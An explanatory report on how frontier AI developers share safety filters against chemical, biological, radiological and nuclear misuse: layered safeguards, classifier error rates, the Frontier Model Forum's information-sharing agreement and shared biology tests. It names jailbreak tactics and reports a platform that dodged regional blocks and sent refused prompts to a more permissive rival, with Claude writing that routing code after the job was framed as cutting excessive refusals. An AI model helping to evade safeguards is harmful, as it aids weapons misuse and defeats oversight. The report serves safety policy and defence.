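# How AI companies share safety filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse

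## What safety filters are and what companies can share

Safety filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse are systems that keep an AI model from helping anyone build such weapons. They are one kind of safeguard, a term for any measure that lowers the chance of misuse, from training a model to refuse dangerous requests to banning a user's account. Some filters are classifiers, which are AI systems that label prompts, answers or whole conversations as harmful or harmless while a model is in use. Others remove dangerous documents from the text a developer will use to train a model.

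Frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available, compete with one another but are trying to block much the same knowledge. If one chatbot refuses a request, the user can also try a rival's. Developers therefore have reason to share at least part of the work, and since 2023 several of them have had an industry body for doing so, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). It is hard to establish how much they share, because the forum has not published the agreement under which its members exchange information, and a company's announcement that it shares something is not evidence that a rival has used it.

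### Dual-use knowledge, uplift and thresholds

CBRN misuse means using a model to acquire, make or deliver a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Nearly all of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate work and weapons. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may both need to know how to grow a virus, and their questions about it can look the same. This overlap is the main reason filtering is difficult, since a filter strict enough to stop every attacker would also stop many biologists.

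Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do harm beyond what they could do with the tools they already have. Researchers usually measure it by comparing how well one group performs with a model and another with only the internet. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes the results as mixed. Earlier studies found little or no effect, generally not statistically significant, but they had few participants and tested models that soon went out of date. A later study by Anthropic found that models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help on tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon.

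Researchers use stand-in tasks as a compromise, because a study in which volunteers tried to make actual biological or chemical weapons could break national law or international treaties. They instead set harmless procedures of similar difficulty, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. The results can still be an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. The Frontier Model Forum faced this problem with a laboratory study of novices that it helped to fund. According to the forum's *Latest from the FMF*, an independent board of biosafety and national security experts would review the findings before publication and decide whether and when to release them.

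Sceptics about uplift argue that a chatbot cannot supply equipment, regulated materials or the skill to carry out complex procedures. Some of that skill may be easier to acquire than it seems. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. The evidence does not yet show whether such advice enables someone to do the laboratory work.

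Most large developers had committed in advance to adding safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability that the developer specifies. During 2025, three companies could no longer say confidently that their newest models fell below such thresholds. OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "High capability" under its Preparedness Framework, as a precaution and without definitive evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 because it could not rule out that further tests would show the model had reached the relevant threshold. At Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think became the first model to trigger an early warning for chemical and biological risk. According to Bengio and colleagues, companies strengthened their filters in 2025 because they could not rule out danger, not because they had proof of it. Each company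 used its own definition of the threshold, so a model that needed strong filters at one might not have needed them at another.

### One request, five layers of protection

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily. The developer may have used a training-data filter to remove dangerous documents before training, so that the model never learned much of the answer. The developer will also have trained the model to refuse such requests. Refusal training works well against blunt questions but less well against jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to make a model give what its safeguards should block. Jailbreaks can be simple. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers got past safeguards by claiming a legitimate research purpose, asking about lesser-known chemical weapons, or just using alternative terms.

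When the question arrives, an input classifier checks it. This is a separate system that developers train on examples of harmful and harmless text. If it scores the prompt as dangerous, the user gets no answer. A carefully disguised prompt may pass. An output classifier then checks what the model writes and can cut the answer off partway through. This is especially useful against disguised prompts, because the purpose of a question is easier to hide than the purpose of a working set of instructions.

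Account monitoring is the slowest layer and the broadest. A user might split one dangerous project into thirty harmless-looking questions over a month, none of which would trigger a classifier. Someone who reviews the whole account is more likely to notice the pattern, and the company can then close the account. In cybersecurity, some providers also block accounts they have linked to known malicious actors before those accounts send a harmful prompt.

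Companies use several layers because each fails in different ways. The layers also depend on the company keeping control of its model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. Classifiers and account monitoring run on the company's own servers, so they don't cover downloaded copies, and a user with some technical skill can retrain a copy to stop refusing requests.

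### Detection rates and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a filter works. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. If a classifier flags 90 of 100 harmful prompts and 5 of 100 harmless ones, its detection rate is 90% and its false-positive rate is 5%. Classifiers tend to produce a score, and the company chooses the score above which it blocks. Lowering this cut-off usually catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. The same classifier might then catch 97 of the harmful prompts and flag 15 of the harmless ones.

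A false-positive rate of 5% can make most flags wrong in real traffic, where far fewer than half of prompts are harmful. If 100 prompts in every million were harmful, the classifier would flag 90 of them, along with 5% of the other 999,900, which is 49,995 harmless prompts. Only about one flag in 560 would be correct. A company that blocked every flagged prompt would mostly block harmless ones, and a company that sent every flag to a human reviewer would need many reviewers.

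Neither rate means much unless readers know what test was used to measure it. Almost any classifier will do well if the harmless half of the test consists of cake recipes, but even a good one may struggle if it consists of questions from graduate virologists. Two companies that both report a 5% false-positive rate could therefore have filters of very different quality, and outsiders can't tell until both companies run the same test.

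### What one company could hand to another

A shared test is one of several things that could change hands. The table sets them out roughly from least to most sensitive.

| What changes hands | What the recipient gains | What could go wrong if it leaked |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of what to block | It learns where another company's specialists draw the line between ordinary science and weapons work. | A detailed definition shows attackers which topics worry specialists most, and which ones the definition misses. |
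| A test set | It can measure its own filter on the same prompts and compare the rates. | Attackers get a list of questions worth asking, and developers who train on the prompts make the scores meaningless. |
| A published method | It can build a similar filter without repeating the failed experiments. | Attackers can already read the method and look for inputs that the design handles badly. |
| Synthetic training examples, which an AI model writes to order | It skips much of the work of collecting labelled text for a classifier. | Some of the harmful examples may contain usable weapons information. |
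| A jailbreak report | It can check whether the same attack works on its own model and fix the hole. | Attackers gain a working technique against every company that has not yet fixed it. |
| Information about a user | It can look for the same person on its own service. | The leak may expose an innocent person's private conversations or warn a guilty one. |
| The classifier's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system | It can run the filter without training one. | Attackers can try inputs against a private copy until one passes, with nobody watching. |

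The order is debatable in places. A published method cannot leak in the ordinary sense, and a test set of expert-written questions may well be more dangerous than the paper describing the filter. The items also differ in the kind of harm they could cause. Information about a user is sensitive for privacy reasons and has little to do with weapons science.

The table shows a trade-off between how much work an item saves the recipient and how risky it is to share. A definition is easy to share and fairly safe, but the recipient still has to build, train and test its own filter. The filter's weights would save it nearly all of that work, but they are what a careful company would least want on a competitor's servers. Jailbreak reports are somewhat unusual because they become less sensitive over time, and are mostly of historical interest once every recipient has fixed the vulnerability. If the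 fixes come quickly, these reports are better suited to exchange between rivals than their place in the table suggests.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The dated announcements in the forum's *Publications*, which run to the end of July 2026, record no later change in membership. That leaves six members, which do not include xAI or any Chinese developer, so information shared only within the forum does not reach those companies.

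Under the criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a company that wants to join must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, and have a review process that could delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside safety research and commit to funding the forum's safety efforts for at least three years. The forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. It chose a definition broader than the current state of the art to let in more companies with something to contribute.

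The forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business associations. Member fees fund it, and representatives of the member companies sit on its board. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, it does not lobby and has three mandates: to identify best practices and help develop standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. The member companies' March 2025 agreement to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities falls under the third mandate.

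Much of the technical work happens in workstreams. The biology workstream aims for a shared understanding of threats, safety evaluations and mitigations, and for common approaches to thresholds, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream*. In the table, these are mostly definitions and methods. There is also a cyber workstream. The nuclear workstream appears to be newer, since a version of the Forum's site menu with a 2025 copyright notice omits it and a version with news from February 2026 includes it. It also covers radiological threats, including attacks on facilities that process radioactive material, according to the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*. Both the biology and nuclear workstreams release material only after domain experts have reviewed it, so their public papers may be a fraction of what members discuss.

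The Frontier Model Forum has no separate workstream for chemistry. The menu in its *Updates* lists biology, cyber, nuclear, AI security and frontier frameworks. The word "chemical" appears only once in the titles of its publications, in a response to a US government request for comments in December 2024. The forum does name chemical threats in its mission, and members may well be working on them privately. Still, the gap fits a wider pattern. Bengio and colleagues note that evaluations of chemical risk have received less attention than those of biological risk.

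In September 2026 OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google, fellow founders of the forum, on a separate standards organisation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) compared it to the self-regulatory body that oversees US brokers. People familiar with the plan told The Information that it would launch in late 2026 or early 2027 (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). A Chinese account of that reporting, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, calls it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and describes a body with more enforcement power than the forum. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit auditors. The planners had not settled who could join or whether the body would run tests itself. They did not expect the first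 round of assessments to cover Meta, a member of the forum, or many developers of open-weight models.

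## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

The Frontier Model Forum had a mandate from the start to build secure channels for sharing safety information, but its members did not sign an agreement to do so until March 2025. According to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it spent the year before the announcement working with its members' technical experts and lawyers. They had to settle what companies would share and what legal protection they would need, partly because competition law limits what rivals may tell each other.

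The forum also held some trial briefings, in which it helped notify researchers at other companies about several jailbreaks Anthropic had published and OpenAI's published reports on threats it had detected. The trials showed that the forum could get a message to the right people at a rival company. Because Anthropic and OpenAI were making this work public anyway, the trials didn't test whether a company would tell its rivals about a problem it would rather keep quiet.

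All the member firms signed the agreement, which is voluntary and deliberately limited to risks to national security and public safety, including CBRN and advanced cyber threats. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says the agreement "enables" signatories to share information, which sounds more like permission with legal protection than a duty.

The fullest public account of the terms is the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. It lists nine purposes for which a company may use the information it receives, all concerning safety and security. They include improving safeguards, designing evaluations and generating synthetic training data to fix known safety gaps. Some such limit was probably necessary, because a company that learns what a rival's unreleased model can do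 in biology also learns something about how good that model is, and could use this in deciding what to build or when to launch.

### Three categories and three test cases

The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data) and other attempts to bypass safeguards. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. This category includes potential threat actors, attack vectors and cyber-threat indicators (traces that can reveal an attack). Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as those related to developing CBRN threats, offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy.

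Suppose a tester at one company finds a style of prompt that gets a model to answer biology questions its classifier should have stopped. This is a vulnerability, and jailbreaks are the first example on the forum's list. The other companies can try the same prompts on their own models, fix whatever fails and keep the prompts as a regression test. The May brief permits each of these steps. The sender doesn't need to pass on the dangerous answers, because the recipients need only the technique.

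Suppose a company finds that its new model is very good at troubleshooting virology experiments, as OpenAI's o3 was. This finding falls under capabilities of concern, but it is harder to share for two reasons. First, the definition doesn't specify how good a model must be before its ability counts, and companies set their own capability thresholds, so the sender has to judge whether the finding is worth reporting. Second, the recipients have no vulnerability to fix. Instead, they are warned that their own next model may have the same ability, so they can test for it earlier and have a filter ready. The warning is most useful before the first company releases its model, but that is also when the company has the strongest commercial reason to withhold it.

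The last case is a user whom one company bans for asking how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and who opens an account with a rival the next day. The rival would want to know about the ban. But the forum defines a threat by what someone does to a model, and this user may have done nothing more than ask questions, which might help him harm people but doesn't harm the model.

A broad reading of the definition could cover the user. If he relied on a jailbreak, he was arguably manipulating the model, and "potential threat actors" could describe him even if he did not. The permitted uses in the May brief also include profiling threat actors and detecting potential misuse, so the drafters probably expected members to share some information about people. Without the text of the agreement, though, it is unclear whether a member could share details of a user who only asked dangerous questions from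 an ordinary account.

### A real case of banned users

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases in which people had used its Claude models for work that could support the development of biological weapons. According to the report, the first began in May, when Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to do gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or enhanced property, on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. They were interested in how the virus transmits and evades the immune system. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they would have done the work at a military research institute.

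Although the classifier had blocked every exchange about the grant, Anthropic investigated further. It traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform sent their traffic through US infrastructure to get around the regional block. It also used a service with zero data retention, which does not store prompts, and this hid what its customers were asking. Its developers had also set it up to send a prompt to a competitor's model when Claude was likely to refuse.

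Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks and shared its findings with "affected AI labs" and government authorities. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform from consumer subscriptions under new identities. Its customers kept reaching Claude through the zero-retention route. The developers wrote a test to check that prompts Claude would normally reject went to a more permissive model instead. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers had presented the job as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

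This case is close to that of the hypothetical banned user, but it fits the forum's definition of a threat better because the platform had evaded a regional block. Its access was unauthorised whatever its customers wanted to know. The same is true of the two cases that involved toxins. In one, a researcher compiled an atlas of venom peptides and built a system to optimise them. In the other, a researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme. Anthropic's classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from known weapons of potentially catastrophic impact. Anthropic said it banned these researchers because of their location. If they had done the same work from a supported country, it would be much less clear that they counted as a threat under the forum's definition.

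The fallback to a competitor also fits awkwardly. Nobody had to jailbreak the second model, which may have been working as its developer intended. The weakness was a difference between two companies' filters, which neither company could find by testing its own model. This is perhaps the best practical argument for exchanging information about users. Anthropic could tell that the platform sent refused prompts elsewhere, but only the other developer could see how its model answered them.

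Singh (2026) writes in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* that the company shared findings from the five cases with authorities and other AI companies where appropriate. Anthropic mentions this sharing in its description of only the first case. The practice seems to extend beyond these five cases, because Anthropic also says that it warned industry counterparts when people developing conventional weapons were working across several platforms. Anthropic doesn't say which labs it told, whether they acted or whether it used the forum's channel. These reports are good evidence that AI companies share user information with each other, but weak evidence about the agreement.

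Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and did not claim that the scientists intended harm. It said that laboratory evaluations are evidence of what the models can do but can't show that anyone would use them for weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* mistakenly applies that remark to these cases, which Anthropic presents as a kind of evidence that evaluations can't provide.

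Companies also risk circulating the names of innocent people. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If it had sent all 35 to its competitors, some scientists doing nothing of concern might have lost access to several AI services at once. Social media companies and other online platforms have been exchanging signals about accounts for longer and have faced the same problem.

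### What members have exchanged

In its February 2026 update, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared information of all three kinds. The Forum mentions security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and "enhanced safety protocols". A jailbreak repository is presumably a collection of attacks, and a recipient could run the whole set against its own model instead of waiting for individual reports. The term "enhanced safety protocols" is vague and could refer to a procedure for human review or a change in how a company trains its classifiers, among other things.

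The forum used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets and documents on emerging practice for how models should respond to dual-use prompts. These resources are the agreement's most relevant output for CBRN filters. If members have adopted them, they may have something close to a shared definition and a shared test, and could compare their filters' detection and false-positive rates on the same questions. The forum says the resources address cyber and biological risks, but doesn't mention chemical, radiological or nuclear risks among those they cover.

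The update contains no figures. Readers can't tell how many entries the jailbreak repositories hold, how much each of the six members contributed, or which companies received what. The forum also doesn't report any effect on a particular filter, such as a change in detection rate after a company used a shared repository. In May the Frontier Model Forum went a little further and wrote that the exchange had led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms, but it gave no example. The forum answers to its members, so it is an interested party. It seems reasonable to accept that some exchange took place, since six companies would have to go along with a false claim, but to suspend judgement on how much it helped.

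The forum promised to say more about the dual-use resources later in 2026. Its publications list, whose latest entry is from July 31, has no title that matches them. The closest are two briefs from July, one on multilingual evaluations for CBRN and cyber risks and the other on AI agents and biological tools. The forum has since released a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, but as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes it, the scale is about cyber misuse. The resources may still exist, since the forum has said it wants to circulate some tools that are too sensitive to publish, and a set of well-chosen biology prompts might be one of them.

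The forum has also made little visible progress on including other companies. In February it said it intended to pilot voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement. The 2025 announcement restricted sharing to member firms. *FMF Information Sharing*, a standing page on the forum's website, repeats the three categories almost word for word but omits that restriction. The omission could reflect a change of policy or only an editorial change. The forum has not named an outside company that has joined. If none has, a platform like the one Anthropic found could send its refused prompts to a developer outside the forum, and that developer would learn of this only if someone told it separately.

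### Sharing, reporting and responding

The May brief mainly distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of knowledge that might prevent harm. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority that something has gone wrong. Incident response is containing the problem and recovering from it. The first three rows of the table follow the Frontier Model Forum's comparison, and the last adds a CBRN example.

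| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Companies and others learn from one another and prevent harm. | An authority learns of the incident and can oversee safety. | The affected company contains the harm and repairs the damage. |
| Timing | It goes on continuously, generally before anything has happened. | It follows an incident, within a defined period. | It starts as soon as someone identifies an incident. |
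| Direction | Information flows between all the participants. | Information usually flows one way, from a company to an authority. | The direction depends on the incident. |
| CBRN illustration | A company tells its rivals about a biology jailbreak that its testers found. | A company notifies a regulator that a user obtained instructions for a weapon. | The company blocks the technique, closes the account and looks for other users who tried it. |

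Response, sharing and reporting can overlap in practice. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic responded by closing accounts and taking down relay networks. It also shared information with other labs, though a specific event had prompted this. It told government authorities too, which looks like reporting, though Anthropic doesn't say that any law required it to.

The forum argues for keeping the activities apart because companies will hold back if talking to one another can trigger a legal duty to report. For example, if a company's classifier failed for an hour and nobody asked anything dangerous in that time, other companies could still learn from the failure. But the company's lawyers might advise against telling them if that also meant notifying a regulator. The forum thinks voluntary channels are better suited to such near misses, and that overly broad reporting rules would discourage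 early warnings.

In slides with the same title as the brief, prepared for a workshop two days later at the US standards agency NIST, the Frontier Model Forum said that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. A government that wants to hear about every serious attempt at CBRN misuse will therefore need another way to find out.

In June, Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, made a similar case to the House Homeland Security subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he said that all members of the forum are party to a voluntary "side agreement". The hearing was about cybersecurity, and his written evidence deals with CBRN sharing only in a footnote, which confirms that the mechanism covers it.

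Meserole advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, arguing that building on trusted relationships is faster and more effective. These channels include the forum's own and the voluntary arrangements that many developers have with US government bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the public could obtain sensitive information that a company had volunteered to an agency. His request suggests that legal uncertainty still discourages companies from sharing, more than a year after the forum's lawyers finished their work on the agreement. He gave no figures for how much the members had shared.

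### The dispute over secrecy and enforcement

Outsiders can't check whether members keep to the agreement, or even what it requires of them. If one member found a serious biology jailbreak and kept it secret for six months, the other five might never find out. A member has some reason to keep quiet, because reporting a flaw reveals to competitors that its safeguards failed. Receiving reports has very little downside, so each company may do best if the others share and it doesn't. The forum's public descriptions mention no penalty for withholding reports. Industry bodies vary a great deal in how much they do, and a signed agreement doesn't show how much this one does.

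Employees could in principle expose a company that withheld information. But in an earlier open letter, reported by Computer Weekly, current and former AI company staff argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the staff were not yet regulated. Declining to share a jailbreak under a voluntary agreement probably breaks no law either, so an employee who reported the company might have little protection.

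The Frontier Model Forum responds that companies share because the exchange is confidential. In its May brief, it argues that information sharing depends heavily on trust and quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Security is another argument for confidentiality, since attackers could use the jailbreaks and test prompts if the forum published them.

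This is a convincing case for keeping the contents secret, but a much weaker one for withholding the terms of the agreement or a yearly total of the reports that members exchanged. An attacker could do little with that total. Separate figures for each company might punish the most candid one, since the member that reported the most flaws would look the least safe, but a single total for all six members would avoid this.

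Enforcement is a harder question, because penalties could backfire. A company that must share may send its competitors many trivial reports and hold back the embarrassing ones while its lawyers dispute them. A voluntary arrangement among six companies also gives each of them some reason to share. They deal with one another repeatedly, and if one took a great deal and gave nothing, the rest would probably notice and share less. That incentive would weaken if the forum admitted many more companies, which it says it wants to do and which seems necessary to address the problem of users moving between services.

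Some of the disagreement might go away if a trusted third party could examine the forum's information sharing. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) quotes transparency commitments roughly along these lines. They allow a developer to withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. The developer should still share more detailed information with trusted actors, including its home government. For the forum, a government agency could read the agreement and a sample of the exchanges, then state publicly whether members were using the agreement.

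The forum says it is exploring appropriate information sharing with government partners, but that is not the same as letting a government inspect what its members tell each other. Companies would also want the assurance Meserole asked Congress for, that information they volunteer to an agency won't later become public. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could also inspect these exchanges, since it would reportedly have more power to enforce its rules than the forum has. But those three companies are among the six whose conduct it would check.

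## Common definitions and tests for biological misuse

Suppose two members of the forum compare their biology classifiers. Company A's classifier catches 95 of the company's 100 harmful test prompts, and Company B's catches 85 of its own 100. A's prompts are all blunt requests for a weapon, while B's include 60 blunt requests and 40 requests for help with laboratory work that an attacker would need. B's classifier catches all the blunt requests and 25 of the laboratory ones. On B's test, A's classifier might catch 57 of the blunt requests and 10 of the laboratory ones, for a total of 67, which would make it weaker than B's despite its higher reported rate.

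The two companies disagreed about what counts as dangerous biology, so their tests measured different things, although neither company measured badly. Between December 2024 and July 2025, the Frontier Model Forum published four papers that give companies a shared vocabulary for biological misuse. None lists the questions a filter should block, although the forum's unpublished guidance on dual-use prompts may do so.

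### Naming the tests

The Frontier Model Forum's first step was a December 2024 taxonomy that sorts biology evaluations by method and subject. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers can repeat on any model. In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker and adapt to the model's answers. Controlled studies measure uplift by comparing results with and without a model. Of the 18 public documents the forum listed, 12 reported benchmarks and 6 reported controlled studies.

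The taxonomy covers four subjects: general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the ability to automate research or weapons development. The forum divides hazardous biological knowledge into six steps, from having an idea for a weapon to amplifying the effects of an attack. With these shared terms, a company can explain to a rival that its test covers the acquisition of materials but not release.

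The most useful distinction for filters is between testing a model's abilities and testing its safeguards. Developers run many biology tests before adding safeguards, to learn what the model could do without them. A safeguard evaluation measures what still gets through once safeguards are in place. Confusing the two could be misleading, since a very capable model might score poorly on a knowledge test only because a classifier blocked most of its answers. Under the taxonomy, each company chooses which tests to run, who writes the questions and what score should cause concern.

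### Who may see a result

Companies also need to agree on how much of a test result they can safely reveal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides this information into three tiers. The last column of the table applies these tiers to an invented example in which a company tested its model on 200 private virology questions and also found a jailbreak.

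| Who may see it | Kinds of information | The invented result in this form |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general method, participants' expertise, main findings and limitations. Where it is safe, also the model's name and a sample task. | The model scored 65%, and human experts scored 40%. The company rates the risk as high and prints one redacted question. |
| Trusted networks, including government agencies, researchers and other AI developers | Full descriptions of the threat, detailed methods and results, and an outline of the techniques that testers used to improve the model's performance. | The model scored 80% on 150 questions about ordinary laboratory skills, but 20% on the 50 questions closest to the threat. A jailbreak exists, but the company does not say how it works or which model it affects. |
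| Private parties, such as the developer, the evaluator and relevant national security bodies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private question sets. | The recipients get all 200 questions, the model's answers and the exact jailbreak. |

Other developers in the trusted network don't receive the questions or the jailbreak, so they know that a flaw exists but can't repeat the test or check their own models for the flaw. The public doesn't receive these or the breakdown of the score. The breakdown suggests that the model is weakest at what would help an attacker most, but without it, most readers would take 65% as a sign of danger.

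The forum announced its information-sharing agreement ten days after it published the tiers, and the two partly conflict. The agreement covers jailbreaks, but the tiers keep specific vulnerabilities out of trusted networks, which include rival developers. The forum allows private disclosure to parties who need the information to make a decision, so one way to reconcile the two is to treat rivals as such parties. Companies may also share a vulnerability more widely after they have fixed it or after a set time, such as 12 months, but a rival with the same flaw could remain exposed until then.

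The forum calls its tiers general recommendations, and a company may move several kinds of information to a higher or lower tier depending on the results. Many of the experts it consulted wanted companies to publish the techniques they use to get the best performance out of a model, but there was too little agreement for the forum to put these in the public tier. Some argued for more openness whenever a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need the details to check the claim and, if it is true, those details give an attacker little help. This seems right for methods and scores, but less so for the test questions, which may be hazardous regardless of the model's score.

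### When to add safeguards, and which ones

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) comes closer to a shared definition of danger. All six members had published a version of the same core threshold. A model crosses this threshold when it gives people with little scientific training significantly more help in obtaining, making or using a biological weapon than they could get elsewhere. The forum calls this "non-expert uplift". A company whose model crosses the threshold should assess the risk further or add safeguards, but crossing it doesn't prove that a novice could build a weapon.

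The members thus agree that they should worry about novices, but not on how much help is "significant", which some replace with "meaningful" or "material". If access to a model raised novices' success at a harmless stand-in procedure from 10% to 15%, the forum's wording would allow one company to call the increase significant and another to call it minor. The forum also recommends that companies weigh several tests together, but says it is unclear which combination would be enough to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

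The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (July 2025) groups safeguards into five functions: limiting what a model knows, shaping how it responds, detecting misuse, controlling access, and supporting defences elsewhere, such as screening DNA orders. It also marks which technical safeguards the forum's members mention in their published safety frameworks. All six mention refusal training and automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, but only some mention classifiers that they train for the purpose, or removing dangerous material from training data. Identity checks are marked as experimental or proposed.

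These marks show what companies wrote in their frameworks, which may differ from the safeguards they use. The categories are also so broad that automated monitoring can mean anything from a keyword search to an analysis of what a conversation is about, so two companies could both have it even if one's filter was far better. The forum says its list is not prescriptive and makes no claim about which combination works best, because researchers are still studying how well safeguards resist new attacks.

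### The Virology Capabilities Test

Companies have made more progress on a shared test of models' knowledge. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, developed the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test with support from the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The questions cover dual-use methods but exclude overtly hazardous material. According to the forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, experts validated the test, and safety teams, regulators and academic researchers who work on AI and biology may use it.

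There is good evidence that rival companies use the same test. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) found in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported results from some version of it in spring 2025. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, quoted on TakeOverBench's score-tracking page *Biological weapons development*, describes the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". This is one of the few times a member company has publicly confirmed that a specific tool reached its rivals through the forum.

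In the format that SecureBio recommends, a model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct answer. SecureBio scored OpenAI's o1 at 35% and o3 at 44%. The comparison of o3 with virology experts that Bengio and colleagues cite appears to come from this test. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52% and outperformed every expert who had taken the test. Of the models SecureBio had evaluated, only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% and also outperformed every expert, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

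The expert comparison is a little rough, because experts often answer only some of the questions while models answer all of them. It also no longer shows progress, because a model that already outperforms every expert can't rank any higher, even though scores can still rise well above 54%.

The test can help a company decide whether its model needs a filter, but it can't show whether the filter works. SecureBio ran it on both OpenAI models with the company's biological content filters switched off. SecureBio tests safeguards separately with BioTIER, which includes prompts that its experts think a model should refuse and prompts that they think it should answer. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%, and it answered 99% of the safe prompts correctly. These figures are similar in kind to the detection and false-positive rates that companies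 would need to compare filters, but the comparison is fair only between companies that accept SecureBio's judgement of which prompts a model should refuse.

### What model reports left out

Companies that use the same test can still report their results in ways that make them hard to compare. In its April 2025 model report, OpenAI used an easier version of the virology test, in which a model picks a single answer. Both o1 and o3 scored 59%, which suggested that the newer model was no better, but the harder format revealed a gap of nine percentage points. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which came out after its report, but readers could not tell how much the format mattered. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the uncertainty around its virology score but no expert score to compare it with, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave an expert score but no uncertainty.

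*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is meant to prevent this. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. A model report should explain what threat a test is relevant to, how the testers built and graded it, and how they tried to get the model's best performance. It should also give the model's score, a human score or other point of comparison, and the company's interpretation. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

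STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a company could score full marks for clearly describing a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues recognise that some details are too sensitive to publish. A company can give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and still earn credit if that body confirms in the model report what it received.

Reed and colleagues counted 23 criteria in the standard and checked the three model reports of spring 2025 against them. Eight criteria were fully met by at least one report, eight were partly met at best, and seven were not met by any. None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of how the testers had tried to get the best performance, or a statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a company registers in advance that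 a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would rule out expert-level troubleshooting skill, so readers can check whether the company followed its own rule.

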